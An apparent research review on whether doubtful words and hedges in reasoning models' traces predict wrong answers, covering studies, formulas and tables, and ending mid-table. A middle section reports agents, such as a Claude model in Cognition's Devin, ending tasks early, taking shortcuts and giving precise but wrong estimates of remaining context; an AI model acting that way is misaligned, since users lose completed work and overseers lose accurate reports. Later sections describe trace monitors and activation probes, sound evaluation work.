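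Adamczewski and Bloom reason that an attempt that failed with the larger budget would also have failed with $300. This assumes that Astra would have worked the same way whatever remaining budget the tool displayed. If Astra had seen its last $50 running out, it might have dropped a weak approach sooner or hurried to finish a promising one. They acknowledge that a model told its true remaining budget might have behaved differently, but they chose to keep the run despite this flaw.

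To check a model's remark about how much of its budget is left, a researcher needs to know which limit the software enforced as well as what the tool displayed. If Astra had written "I have nearly half my budget left" after spending $300 in real money, the remark would have been wrong about the intended budget but right about the cutoff, because the software used the same faulty meter to stop attempts.

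A model can also stop because it ran out of budget even when the budget was not the main cause of its failure. Adamczewski and Bloom later gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, which brought the number of resolved conjectures to five. Of the 63 that stayed open, 56 had each received two to five complete attempts, 172 in total.

### The dispute over effort on long puzzles

A model might also cut its effort short without mentioning time. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for 8 disks.

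Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote longer traces as puzzles grew, until roughly the size at which accuracy fell to near zero, and then wrote shorter ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 mostly stayed well below their limit of 64,000 tokens, which the prompts did not mention. The researchers interpret the decline as a sign of a limit on how models scale their reasoning. They did not count remarks about being stuck or giving up, so it is unclear whether the traces contain any. The decline was steepest in o3-mini, whose traces OpenAI hides.

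In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that output limits explain much of the collapse. He quotes a model that stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution, writing "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The output came from a Twitter user's informal replication, so it doesn't show how common such remarks are. It also doesn't mention a limit, and a model can reasonably keep its reply short however much room it has left.

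Lawsen's own arithmetic weakens the argument. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution requires

tokens ≈ 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) + a fixed overhead

Listing the moves for 8 disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the 64,000-token limit. The list does not exceed the limit until 13 disks, but most models collapsed before 9. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models were poorly calibrated about their capacity and stopped because of *perceived* limits. If so, "too long" would reflect a wrong estimate of the limit, but he offers no direct evidence of what the models' estimates were.

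The position of the errors counts against this explanation. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move in the 8-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. A model that stops partway through a correct list leaves it incomplete but makes no illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a smaller budget. It used puzzles of up to 8 disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no output reached.

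Occasional errors could produce a collapse without any decision to stop. If a model had a 99.9% chance of getting each token right, it would complete the 2,550-token solution for 8 disks without an error only about 8% of the time. However, a constant error rate cannot fully explain the collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks even though it got past move 100 with 10.

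Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for a firm result. The test shows that the models know the method, but this program is common in textbooks. Writing it is also a different task from carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake.

Lawsen's best point is about another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, no solution exists, so a model that called the puzzle impossible would have been right but scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later called his reply a joke filled with errors, but the impossible puzzles were a fault in the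 original study.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had a model solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages and also found that it used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was beyond its ability. The paper attributes this partly to early failures and partly to "an implicit recognition of task infeasibility". Token counts alone cannot separate these explanations, because a model would write less whether it recognized that the task was hopeless or went wrong early without noticing.

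### Agents that stop early because they expect to run out of room

The clearest reports of a mistaken belief about limits involve agents, which work through long tasks by calling tools. Their context window fills with earlier steps, so they can run out of room. In 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model approached its context limit, it began to summarize its progress and settled more quickly on fixes that would finish the task.

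Cognition called this "context anxiety". Fortune (2025) reported that it could be useful near a real limit, but that the company also saw the model take shortcuts or leave tasks unfinished when plenty of room remained. *The model that learned to worry*, a second-hand account by the blogger fischerafael, adds that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave precise but wrong numbers. Part of Cognition's fix was to enable a version with a one-million-token context window.

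The context limit here was real, but the model's estimate of how much space remained was wrong. The belief also affected the work, so a remark such as "I'm running out of context" would have been more than a stock phrase. A developer could check such a remark by comparing the model's estimate with the token count the software records. Neither Cognition's description nor the press coverage gives a rate for these errors or for explicit remarks about space in the unfinished tasks.

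Anthropic has described the same problem in long-running agents, where some models end tasks early when they near what they treat as their context limit. One remedy is a context reset, which clears the context window and lets the agent continue from its saved notes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the company added resets for Sonnet 4.5, and cites them as an example of a workaround whose assumptions can become outdated as models improve.

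## Whether words such as "guess" and "stuck" predict wrong answers

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) measured how likely an answer is to be wrong when a particular word appears in the reasoning trace, using traces from R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. "Guess" and "stuck" came near the top of their list of words that accompany errors. The size of the effect differs greatly between the two models, and between a test they mostly passed and one they mostly failed.

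### How the study worked

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues tested R1 and Claude on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 problems drawn largely from mathematics competitions. R1 solved 72.5% of them and Claude 69.1%. The researchers also used only the open-ended text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. R1 got 8.6% of these right and Claude 9.2%. The prompt asked for an explanation, a short answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%.

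Omni-Judge, a language model trained to mark answers to Omni-MATH problems, compared each mathematics answer with the reference answer. For Humanity's Last Exam, a human expert and OpenAI's o3-mini marked every answer separately. Their marks matched for about 93% of R1's answers and 94% of Claude's, and the researchers excluded the other answers.

They then reduced the words in the traces to dictionary form, so that "guesses" and "guessing" count as "guess", and kept those that appeared in at least 300 traces for each model on each test. For each remaining word they calculated a relative accuracy:

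relative accuracy = accuracy of the traces that contain the word / accuracy of all traces

A value of 1 means traces with the word are as accurate as the average trace, and a value below 1 means they are less accurate. The threshold of 300 removes rare words, whose accuracy could vary widely by chance.

The method splits text into single words, so it cannot detect an admission that takes several. For example, it treats "I give up", which Wu and colleagues counted in the radio puzzles, as three common words. "Up" is on the list, with an average relative accuracy of 0.95, but most of its uses are presumably in phrases such as "set up" and "add up".

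### What "guess" and "stuck" predicted

On Omni-MATH, R1 answered 72.5% of problems correctly overall. When its trace contained "guess", its accuracy was 0.42 times that, or about 30%. About 70% of the answers with "guess" in the trace were therefore wrong, compared with 27.5% overall.

For Humanity's Last Exam, the same calculation puts the chance of a correct answer at 0.69 × 8.6%, or about 6%. The chance of a wrong answer rises from 91.4% to about 94%, which would hardly change what a reader does with the answer.

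The table gives the relative accuracies with their 95% intervals, and converts each one into the accuracy of the traces that contain the word.

| Model and test | All traces | "Guess": relative accuracy | "Guess": accuracy | "Stuck": relative accuracy | "Stuck": accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, Omni-MATH | 72.5% | 0.42 ± 0.06 | 30% (26–35%) | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 37% (33–41%) |
| Claude, Omni-MATH | 69.1% | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 55% (52–59%) | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 54% (50–58%) |
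| R1, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.6% | 0.69 ± 0.29 | 5.9% (3.4–8.4%) | 0.71 ± 0.29 | 6.1% (3.6–8.6%) |
| Claude, Humanity's Last Exam | 9.2% | 0.76 ± 0.23 | 7.0% (4.9–9.1%) | 0.81 ± 0.32 | 7.5% (4.5–10.4%) |

Only R1's results on Omni-MATH would justify distrusting an answer because of a single word. Claude was still right more than half the time when it wrote "guess" or "stuck" on the same problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the intervals for "guess" end just below 1 and those for "stuck" reach or exceed 1, so the data are compatible with almost no effect.

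Part of the reason is that R1 already gets 91.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam wrong, so its error rate can rise by at most 8.6 points. The link between "guess" and wrong answers also seems weaker there, since R1's accuracy when it uses the word is 31% below its usual value, compared with 58% below on Omni-MATH.

Relative accuracy doesn't show how many wrong answers a word would catch. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues do not report how many traces contain each word, but the widths of the intervals allow a rough estimate. If *n* traces contain a word and a share *p* of them are right, a standard 95% interval for *p* extends this far on each side:

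1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For "guess" in R1's Omni-MATH traces, the interval of ±0.06 corresponds to about 4.4 percentage points of accuracy, which implies that roughly 430 traces, or a tenth of the total, contain the word. About 300 of those answers would be wrong, of the roughly 1,220 that R1 got wrong overall, so the recall of "guess" is around 25%. Among the traces without the word, about 23% of answers would still be wrong. The word is therefore a good reason to distrust an R1 answer in competition mathematics, but its absence should raise confidence only slightly.

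### The five-word rule

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also tested a simple rule, which treats an answer as wrong if its trace contains any of the five words with the strongest link to errors. Judging by the order of their list, these are "complexity", "guess", "stuck", "hard" and "involved". They scored the rule with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which compares a yes-or-no prediction with the actual outcome:

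MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of wrong answers the rule flags, FN the wrong answers it misses, FP the right answers it flags, and TN the right answers it doesn't flag. A perfect rule scores 1, a rule no better than chance scores 0, and a rule that is always mistaken scores −1.

| Test set | Wrong, flagged (TP) | Wrong, missed (FN) | Right, flagged (FP) | Right, left alone (TN) | MCC |
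|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 317 | 200 | 160 | 357 | 0.305 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 46 | 24 | 31 | 39 | 0.215 |

For Omni-MATH, the formula gives (317 × 357 − 160 × 200) / √(477 × 517 × 517 × 557) = 0.305. The rule flags 61% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones. The Humanity's Last Exam figure comes from only 140 answers, so its margin of error is roughly ±0.16.

Both test sets contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the full tests do not. If the rule flagged right answers and wrong answers as often as it did in the test sets, it would flag about 40% of all answers on the full Omni-MATH, where the two models together got 29% wrong, and 45% of the flagged answers would be wrong. On the full Humanity's Last Exam, 94% of flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 91% of all answers, and the MCC would drop to about 0.13.

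A small neural network that used 25 words did somewhat better on Omni-MATH, with an MCC of 0.354, and about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, with 0.229. It still had some ability to predict wrong answers when the researchers trained it on one test and applied it to the other, with MCCs of 0.239 on Omni-MATH and 0.263 on Humanity's Last Exam. This suggests the words carry some information that isn't specific to one set of questions.

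The models' stated confidence scored far lower, at 0.065 on Omni-MATH and 0.085 on Humanity's Last Exam, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. The main text describes a confidence threshold, but according to the appendix, the researchers predicted "right" or "wrong" at random, using the stated confidence as the probability of "right". An answer with a stated confidence of 95% therefore had a 95% chance of being predicted right, even if the model usually stated 99% and 95% indicated doubt. A threshold could have picked out such answers. The random method also predicted "wrong" for only 1 of the 140 answers from Humanity's Last Exam, so the 0.085 score depends entirely on that one answer.

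### Why hedging in general predicts less

The same study measured ordinary hedging as the share of a trace's sentences that contain a word or phrase from a fixed list, such as "might", "perhaps" or "it seems that". Traces with more hedging were less accurate, but the correlations were small.

| | R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −0.10 | −0.04 |

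Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. Even the strongest of these correlations, −0.24, accounts for under 6% of the variation, and the weakest could be due to chance.

The word list explains some of this. It includes "could", "would", "should" and "may", which often express no doubt in mathematics, as in "we could factor this" or "the sum would be 12". It also includes "generally", "essentially" and "rather", but omits "maybe", "guess" and "stuck". The measure therefore picks up much ordinary mathematical prose and misses some of the plainest statements of doubt.

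A hedge may also apply to only one step, and models hedge more on hard tests whether or not the answer is wrong. The median trace had hedges in about 10% of its sentences on Omni-MATH and 20% on Humanity's Last Exam.

Words that signal a change of direction, such as "wait", have a similar weakness. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared sentence openings before and after a model settled on its answer, using Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and a Gemma 4 model. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after. A model can therefore keep writing "wait" when its answer is no longer in doubt, which is one reason to track doubt through the trace instead of only counting words.

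### Topic, selection and length

Some words on the list of 25, such as "four", "positions", "combination", "called" and "per", have no obvious connection with doubt. Several probably indicate the type of problem. "Positions" and "combination" are common in discrete mathematics, which covers topics such as counting and arrangements. R1 solved only 58% of the discrete problems in Omni-MATH. Dividing 58% by its overall accuracy of 72.5% gives a relative accuracy of 0.80 for discrete mathematics, the same as its figure for "position".

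Topic cannot explain R1's relative accuracy of 0.42 when its trace contains "guess", because no subject or difficulty level in the study's breakdown of Omni-MATH comes close to that figure. Topic could explain the result for Claude, whose relative accuracy is 0.80 both when its trace contains "guess" and on discrete mathematics problems. For Claude, the word is therefore about as informative as knowing that the problem is in discrete mathematics.

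Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also chose the words for their link to errors, apparently using all the traces, including those on which they later tested the rule. Searching a large vocabulary this way picks up some words by luck, and even words with a real link tend to look more predictive than they are. This matters little for R1's "guess" on Omni-MATH, whose interval ends far below 1, but more for the results on Humanity's Last Exam. The scores of 0.305 and 0.215 are also probably a little too high. A clean test would apply the five words, unchanged, to new questions or a new model.

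Length probably also explains part of the link. The full list of words that accompany errors includes common words such as "an", "not" and "be", with average relative accuracies of 0.96 or 0.97. They are probably on the list because a long trace has more chances to contain any given word, and long traces were less accurate on Omni-MATH. R1 lost about 6.2 points of accuracy there for every extra 1,000 words. For length alone to explain the fall from 72.5% to 30%, traces with "guess" would have to be nearly 7,000 words longer than average, a very large difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy showed no pattern with length.

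The more recent *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports a case in which a count of hedges no longer predicted wrong answers once output length was controlled for. Counting "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's output on MATH-500 gave an AUROC of 0.807. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the part of the count that output length could predict was removed, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

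Correcting for length may be too strict if the aim is to detect when a model is stuck. A stuck model often writes more because it is stuck, so the correction also removes some of the real signal. But for someone who only wants a warning, the result suggests that counting words such as "guess" and "stuck" would not have improved on using output length alone in this case.

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that all of the study's evidence is correlational. A hard problem could produce both the word "stuck" and the wrong answer, in which case deleting the word would not improve the answer. The word can predict errors without causing them, but it may stop doing so if training changes how the model writes.

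### The grading and the question counts

Some of the answers that the study counts as wrong were probably right. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, compared Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini as graders of newer models. On 4,181 cleaned-up Omni-MATH problems, the two graders disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements. After setting aside those involving dataset errors, they found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4% of the rest, usually because it failed to recognize that two differently written answers were equal.

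The two graders disagreed most on the hardest problems, so the grading errors were not random. If R1 also writes "guess" more often on hard problems, Omni-Judge could have marked some correct answers containing the word as wrong. That would exaggerate the link between the word and wrong answers, whereas random errors would weaken it. Ballon and colleagues did not regrade R1's answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

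They also found 61 problems that originally came with an image, but most of these problems' entries in the dataset no longer include it. Omni-Judge will usually give no credit to a model that correctly writes that such a problem is missing information. This may partly explain why "missing" and "information" are on the list of 25 words, though 61 problems are too few to explain much.

The question counts for Humanity's Last Exam do not add up as printed. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues start with 3,000 questions and remove 316 that are not text-only, which leaves 2,684. Removing 412 multiple-choice questions as well should leave 2,272, but they report 2,088. Their breakdown by subject covers only 1,427 questions for R1 and 1,438 for Claude. Dropping the answers on which the graders disagreed would explain only part of this further drop, because it would still leave about 1,950.

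The classifier's test set contains 70 right answers, which should be a fifth of the total, so there should be about 350 in all. Two models with accuracies near 9% would need to answer roughly 1,950 questions each to get that many right. The main analysis therefore probably used the larger set of questions, and the subject breakdown seems to leave out several hundred of them. R1's accuracy is also given as 8.6% in the results table but 8.9% in the text. With either figure, traces containing "guess" are right about 6% of the time.

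### Marker density in answers to the same question

In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so differences in topic or difficulty between questions could not explain the results. They used models distilled from R1 to generate 100 responses to each question from mathematics, science and programming tests. They counted certain words in each response and divided the count by the response's length, so that long responses would not score higher just for being long. For each question, they subtracted the average score of the right responses from the average score of the wrong ones, then averaged these differences over the whole test.

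Wrong responses had a higher density of both hedging markers ("perhaps", "maybe", "possibly", "it seems", "might", "could") and "thinking markers" ("however", "wait", "alternatively", "hmm"). This is better evidence that doubtful wording goes with errors than a comparison across different questions would be. It does not directly confirm the results for "guess" and "stuck", because neither word is on the lists.

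Wang and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict from the markers whether a response was right. They report F1 scores of 0.7469 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.8637 for one with 14 billion. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These F1 scores don't show what share of responses were right, and they are hard to interpret without it. If F1 treats "right" as the class to detect, a program that called every response right would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the model's accuracy. Its F1 would be 0.75 for a model with 60% accuracy and 0.86 for one with 76%. The classifiers may be much better than such a program, but the F1 scores do not establish that.

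Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, looked at phrases that are closer to admissions. In all the models they tested, phrases for abandoning an approach, such as "this approach is wrong" or "let me try another way", were 4.1 to 4.3 times more common in wrong traces. They counted phrases per trace, so the difference could be partly because wrong traces are longer.

They did control for length when testing two other signals. They took 960 traces by Nemotron-4B, a small NVIDIA model, on the 2024 AIME and divided them into five groups by word count. Within these groups, the model recalculated the same numbers more often in wrong traces than in right ones. It also used phrases such as "can't be right" more often in wrong traces, but the difference was smaller. Each group still mixed easy and hard problems, though. Together, these two studies make it unlikely that length explains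 the whole link between expressions of doubt and errors, although length did explain all of it in the Qwen3-8B result.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the analysis of "guess" and "stuck" on the full traces of a model released in 2026. The closest replication, *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026), examined hedges in seven models on three multiple-choice tests. It used full traces for four open-weight models and provider-written summaries for the other three, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

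Because models express doubt in different words, they built a separate list of hedges for each model from 90 of its traces. They did the same for words that accompany checking, such as "verify", and combined the two counts:

hedge-to-verify ratio = number of hedges / (number of checking words + 1)

A trace with no hedges has a ratio of zero. Across all seven models, 1,384 of 5,455 traces had no hedges, and 96.1% of those ended in the right answer.

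| Model | Text available | Traces with no hedge | Accuracy of those traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Full trace | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 57.1% |

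The Gemini figure comes from only seven traces. The high share for Claude may partly reflect the summarizer's wording.

Pandey and colleagues checked by hand the 54 apparent errors among the traces without hedges and judged only 8 to be real mistakes, which would raise the accuracy of these traces to 99.4%. But they did not hand-check the 1,330 answers marked right, so any errors among those would have gone unnoticed.

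The presence of a hedge is much less informative than its absence. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies that traces with at least one hedge were still right about 75% of the time. Roughly 95% of the wrong answers had a hedge in their traces. As predictors of wrong answers, hedges in these models therefore have high recall and low precision, the reverse of "guess" in R1's mathematics traces.

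This study is also a fairer test of stated confidence than the weighted coin was. The hedge-to-verify ratio and the models' stated confidence performed about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.751 and 0.745. Combining them raised the average to 0.790, so each contains some information that the other lacks. All the questions were multiple-choice, where a guess is right fairly often, so the result may not carry over to open-ended problems.

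Other work from 2026 also links hedging to wrong answers but differs on how useful the signal is. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which had models categorize classroom talk, found words such as "might" and "could" more often in incorrect reasoning. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), a second pass used each full trace to rate how likely the answer was to be right. The version with instructions to pay attention to hedging was consistently the weakest of the methods compared.

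Hedging in final answers also seems to predict errors only weakly. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and answers without one 40.2%, but the AUROC was only 0.56. About a quarter of the wrong answers contained a hedge, so a user relying on the wording would have had no warning of the rest.

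## Measuring doubt across the whole trace

A search for words such as "guess" shows only whether a trace contains them. It does not measure how often the model expressed doubt or confidence, whether it checked the steps it doubted, or how far into the trace the doubt appeared. Some newer measures cover part of this by comparing doubt with confidence, comparing doubt with checking, or using a second model to judge the whole trace.

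### Comparing doubtful and confident phrases

*Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of language in traces from four open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, QwQ-32B and two models distilled from R1. The questions came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and the 2023 AMC, an easier US competition.

They built a separate phrase list for each model. They began with the human-sounding expressions in its traces, such as "wait", and left out purely mathematical steps. They counted each expression in every trace and kept those whose counts best predicted whether the final answer was right. For gpt-oss-20b, "wait", "yes" and "exactly" were among the most predictive. They dropped "so", which predicted almost nothing. They sorted the remaining phrases into doubtful and confident ones and used GPT-5 to check the sorting.

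The doubtful phrases include many admissions ("give up", "I'm stuck", "guess", "time limited", "the best I can do") and weak hedges such as "might" and "hmm". The confident phrases range from "I'm confident" and "no mistake" to "therefore", "easy" and "go with". This means an admitted guess can count as both doubtful and confident, as in "I'm going to go with that, but I'm not 100% sure", from the trace about Parfait d'Amour.

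The next step is to cut the trace into equal stages, for example 50, and calculate the density of doubtful and confident phrases in each. The *confidence differential*, or ConfDiff, is the share of stages so far in which doubt is denser than confidence:

ConfDiff(s) = (number of stages from 1 to s with more doubt than confidence) / s

If this share exceeds a threshold, the method flags the question as one the model will probably get wrong. The table shows the method applied to an invented trace with five stages and a threshold of 60%. The stages are equally long, so comparing counts gives the same result as comparing densities.

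| Stage | Doubtful phrases | Confident phrases | More doubt? | ConfDiff so far | Above 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | No | 0 of 1 (0%) | No |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | Yes | 1 of 2 (50%) | No |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | Yes | 2 of 3 (67%) | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | No | 2 of 4 (50%) | No |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | Yes | 3 of 5 (60%) | No |

A program monitoring this trace as the model wrote it would stop the model after stage 3, before confidence recovered in stage 4. ConfDiff also ignores the size of each gap, so stage 5, with eight doubtful phrases against one, counts the same as if it had five against four. In the actual method, each stage has its own threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers left alone.

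### How many questions lie behind the 100%

A simpler test in the paper compares how often doubtful and confident phrases appear near the end of the trace. For all four models, every answer was wrong when doubtful phrases were more frequent. When confident phrases were more frequent, 80.2% to 97.6% of answers were right, depending on the model.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many questions had more doubt near the end, but their other figures allow an estimate. They describe the test as about 120 questions, although the accuracies they report fit a total of 130, of which gpt-oss-20b got 97 right. The model got every question with more doubt near the end wrong, so all 97 right answers belong to the confident group. That group's accuracy was 80.2%, so it had about 121 questions, which leaves about 9 with more doubt.

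| Model | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when confidence dominates | Questions with more doubt (estimate) | Share of wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97 | 33 | 80.2% | 9 | 25% |
| QwQ-32B | 93 | 37 | 86.0% | 22 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73 | 57 | 90.6% | 49 | 85% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 100 | 30 | 97.6% | 28 | 90% |

These estimates assume that no trace had equal amounts of doubt and confidence. They are also approximate, because the percentages for three of the models don't convert exactly into whole numbers of questions.

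The 100% is the test's precision. Its recall varies widely between models. For gpt-oss-20b, the precision is based on about nine questions, all answered incorrectly, so the true rate could be around 70%, which is still far above the model's base rate of 25%. But roughly three quarters of the model's wrong answers came after traces in which confidence dominated near the end.

Another reason for caution is that Zhang and colleagues chose phrases that predicted right and wrong answers, apparently using the same questions on which they measured the 100%. They later ran a stricter check on ConfDiff, choosing the phrases on one part of the data, setting the thresholds on a second and testing on a third. ConfDiff again classified 86.2% of questions correctly. This supports ConfDiff, but they did not run the check on the simpler test that produced the 100%.

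The method also depends heavily on having the right phrases. In a separate comparison, average accuracy was 85.1% with the full lists, 74.7% without generic expressions, and 67.2% with a random half of the phrases removed.

### What stopping early saved and cost

Zhang and colleagues used ConfDiff to stop reasoning that seemed likely to fail. When it flagged a question, the software ended the trace, told the model that the question was beyond its ability, and asked for a possible approach in fewer than five steps. This is a form of abstention, because the user would get an outline instead of an answer that was probably wrong. A system prompt that only invited the models to admit they could not solve a question produced no abstentions.

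They tested a second monitor, a probe that doesn't use the trace. It reads the model's internal activity at the last token of the question and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. If the probe predicts failure, the software starts the reply with a statement that the question is too hard, and the model continues with an outline.

The paper reports that monitoring cut token use by 62.7% to 93.6% on questions that the models originally got wrong. These figures are for the better of the two monitors for each model, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. The savings over all questions were much smaller.

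| Model | Phrases: tokens saved on wrong answers | Phrases: accuracy lost | Probe: tokens saved on wrong answers | Probe: accuracy lost | Better monitor: tokens saved on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.7% | 0 points | 17.4% | 0.9 points | 20.8% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 37.7% | 2.3 points | 69.7% | 3.1 points | 16.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.4% | 0 points | 86.2% | 0.9 points | 42.4% |
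| QwQ-32B | 55.4% | 0 points | 93.6% | 0 points | 27.9% |

When Zhang and colleagues raised the 4,096-token limit to each model's maximum, the better monitor still saved 56% to 95% on the wrongly answered questions, so the limit doesn't explain the savings. The loss in accuracy was small. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B lost 2.3 points with the phrase monitor, which corresponds to three right answers out of 100.

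The phrase monitor's results are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of ConfDiff. For the other three models, the monitor reportedly flagged every question with a wrong answer and none with a right one. But in the comparison of phrase lists, ConfDiff classified only 84% to 89% of questions correctly for the same three models. With QwQ-32B, it misjudged about 21 of the 130 questions. The perfect results may come from fitting the thresholds to the same questions used to test the monitor. The 86.2% from the stricter check is a safer guide to how ConfDiff would perform on new competition problems.

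The probe classified 96.7% to 98.9% of the mathematics questions correctly before the models had written any reasoning. A classifier given only the competition each question came from reached 63% to 67%, so the source does not fully explain the probe's accuracy. Another classifier, which used features such as the question's length and notation, reached 56% to 72%. Within GSM8K, the probe's accuracy was lower, at 70% to 89%.

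Zhang and colleagues also trained the probe on Humanity's Last Exam and applied it to GSM8K and AIME, where it flagged at least 90% of the questions each model got wrong. They do not report how often it also flagged questions the models got right in this test, and a probe that flagged every question would have caught all the wrong answers.

If the probe can predict failure from a model's internal activity before the model starts reasoning, doubt expressed later in the trace may partly reflect the difficulty of the question rather than something that went wrong in that attempt.

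### Comparing doubt with checking

Doubt need not be a bad sign if the model then checks the step it doubts. Pandey and colleagues try to account for this with a hedge-to-verify ratio, which is the number of hedges divided by one more than the number of checking phrases. A trace with six hedges has a ratio of 3 if it has one checking phrase and a ratio of 1 if it has five.

The ratio doesn't depend on the order of the words, so it can't be used to show that checking followed doubt. A model that checks an early step five times and then ends with six hedges gets the same score as one that resolves each doubt as it arises. Phrases such as "let me check" also count even if the model doesn't go on to check anything.

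*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 277,534 reasoning steps from mathematics traces into 17 categories and found that when models double-check an answer they have already reached, the check is mostly shallow and rarely changes anything of substance. But a prompt that asked for fuller reflection led to corrections in 43 of 62 cases where a model had previously failed to correct itself.

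The hedge-to-verify ratio has an advantage over ConfDiff in how its words were chosen. Pandey and colleagues asked several language models for words that express doubt or checking and kept those the models agreed on. Software then searched each tested model's traces for phrases with similar meanings. None of these steps used information about which answers were right, so the lists could not be fitted to the outcomes. However, the researchers chose the similarity cutoff separately for each model by inspecting the results.

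The 96% accuracy of traces without hedges was measured on Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). None of these tests is mainly mathematical, so the result may not hold for competition mathematics, where R1 and the models in *Stop Before You Fail* produced most of the doubt discussed so far.

The ratio ranks traces that contain hedges from least to most doubtful. Its AUROC was above chance for all 21 combinations of model and test, but varied from 0.64 to 0.84.

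Pandey and colleagues also used the measure to decide which answers to show a user. Their rule accepts an answer if its trace has no hedges, provided such traces are common enough for that model. For the other answers, it combines the ratio with the model's stated confidence and accepts those that score above a threshold. The rule accepted 71% of all answers, and 89.7% of those were right, compared with about 80.5% of all answers. These figures imply that around 58% of the withheld answers were also right. A stricter threshold would make the accepted answers more reliable but withhold more correct ones.

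### Behavioral lift

Phrase lists can miss doubt in unusual wording and count phrases that express none. Another language model can instead read the whole trace. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* on 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Some were reasoning models, and the others were ordinary models that had written out their working. Seven of the 15 could also take images.

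GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained nine behaviours, including correcting a step, testing a hypothesis and acknowledging uncertainty. The last of these covers any explicit doubt or confusion, from "maybe" to "I'm confused", so it includes hedges as well as admissions. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated its *behavioral lift*:

lift = accuracy of traces with the behaviour − accuracy of traces without it

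A positive lift means that traces with the behaviour are more accurate, and a negative lift means that they are less accurate. The lift for expressed uncertainty was negative in all the main groups of models. (The lifts below come from unrounded accuracies.)

| Models and tests | Accuracy with expressed uncertainty | Accuracy without it | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
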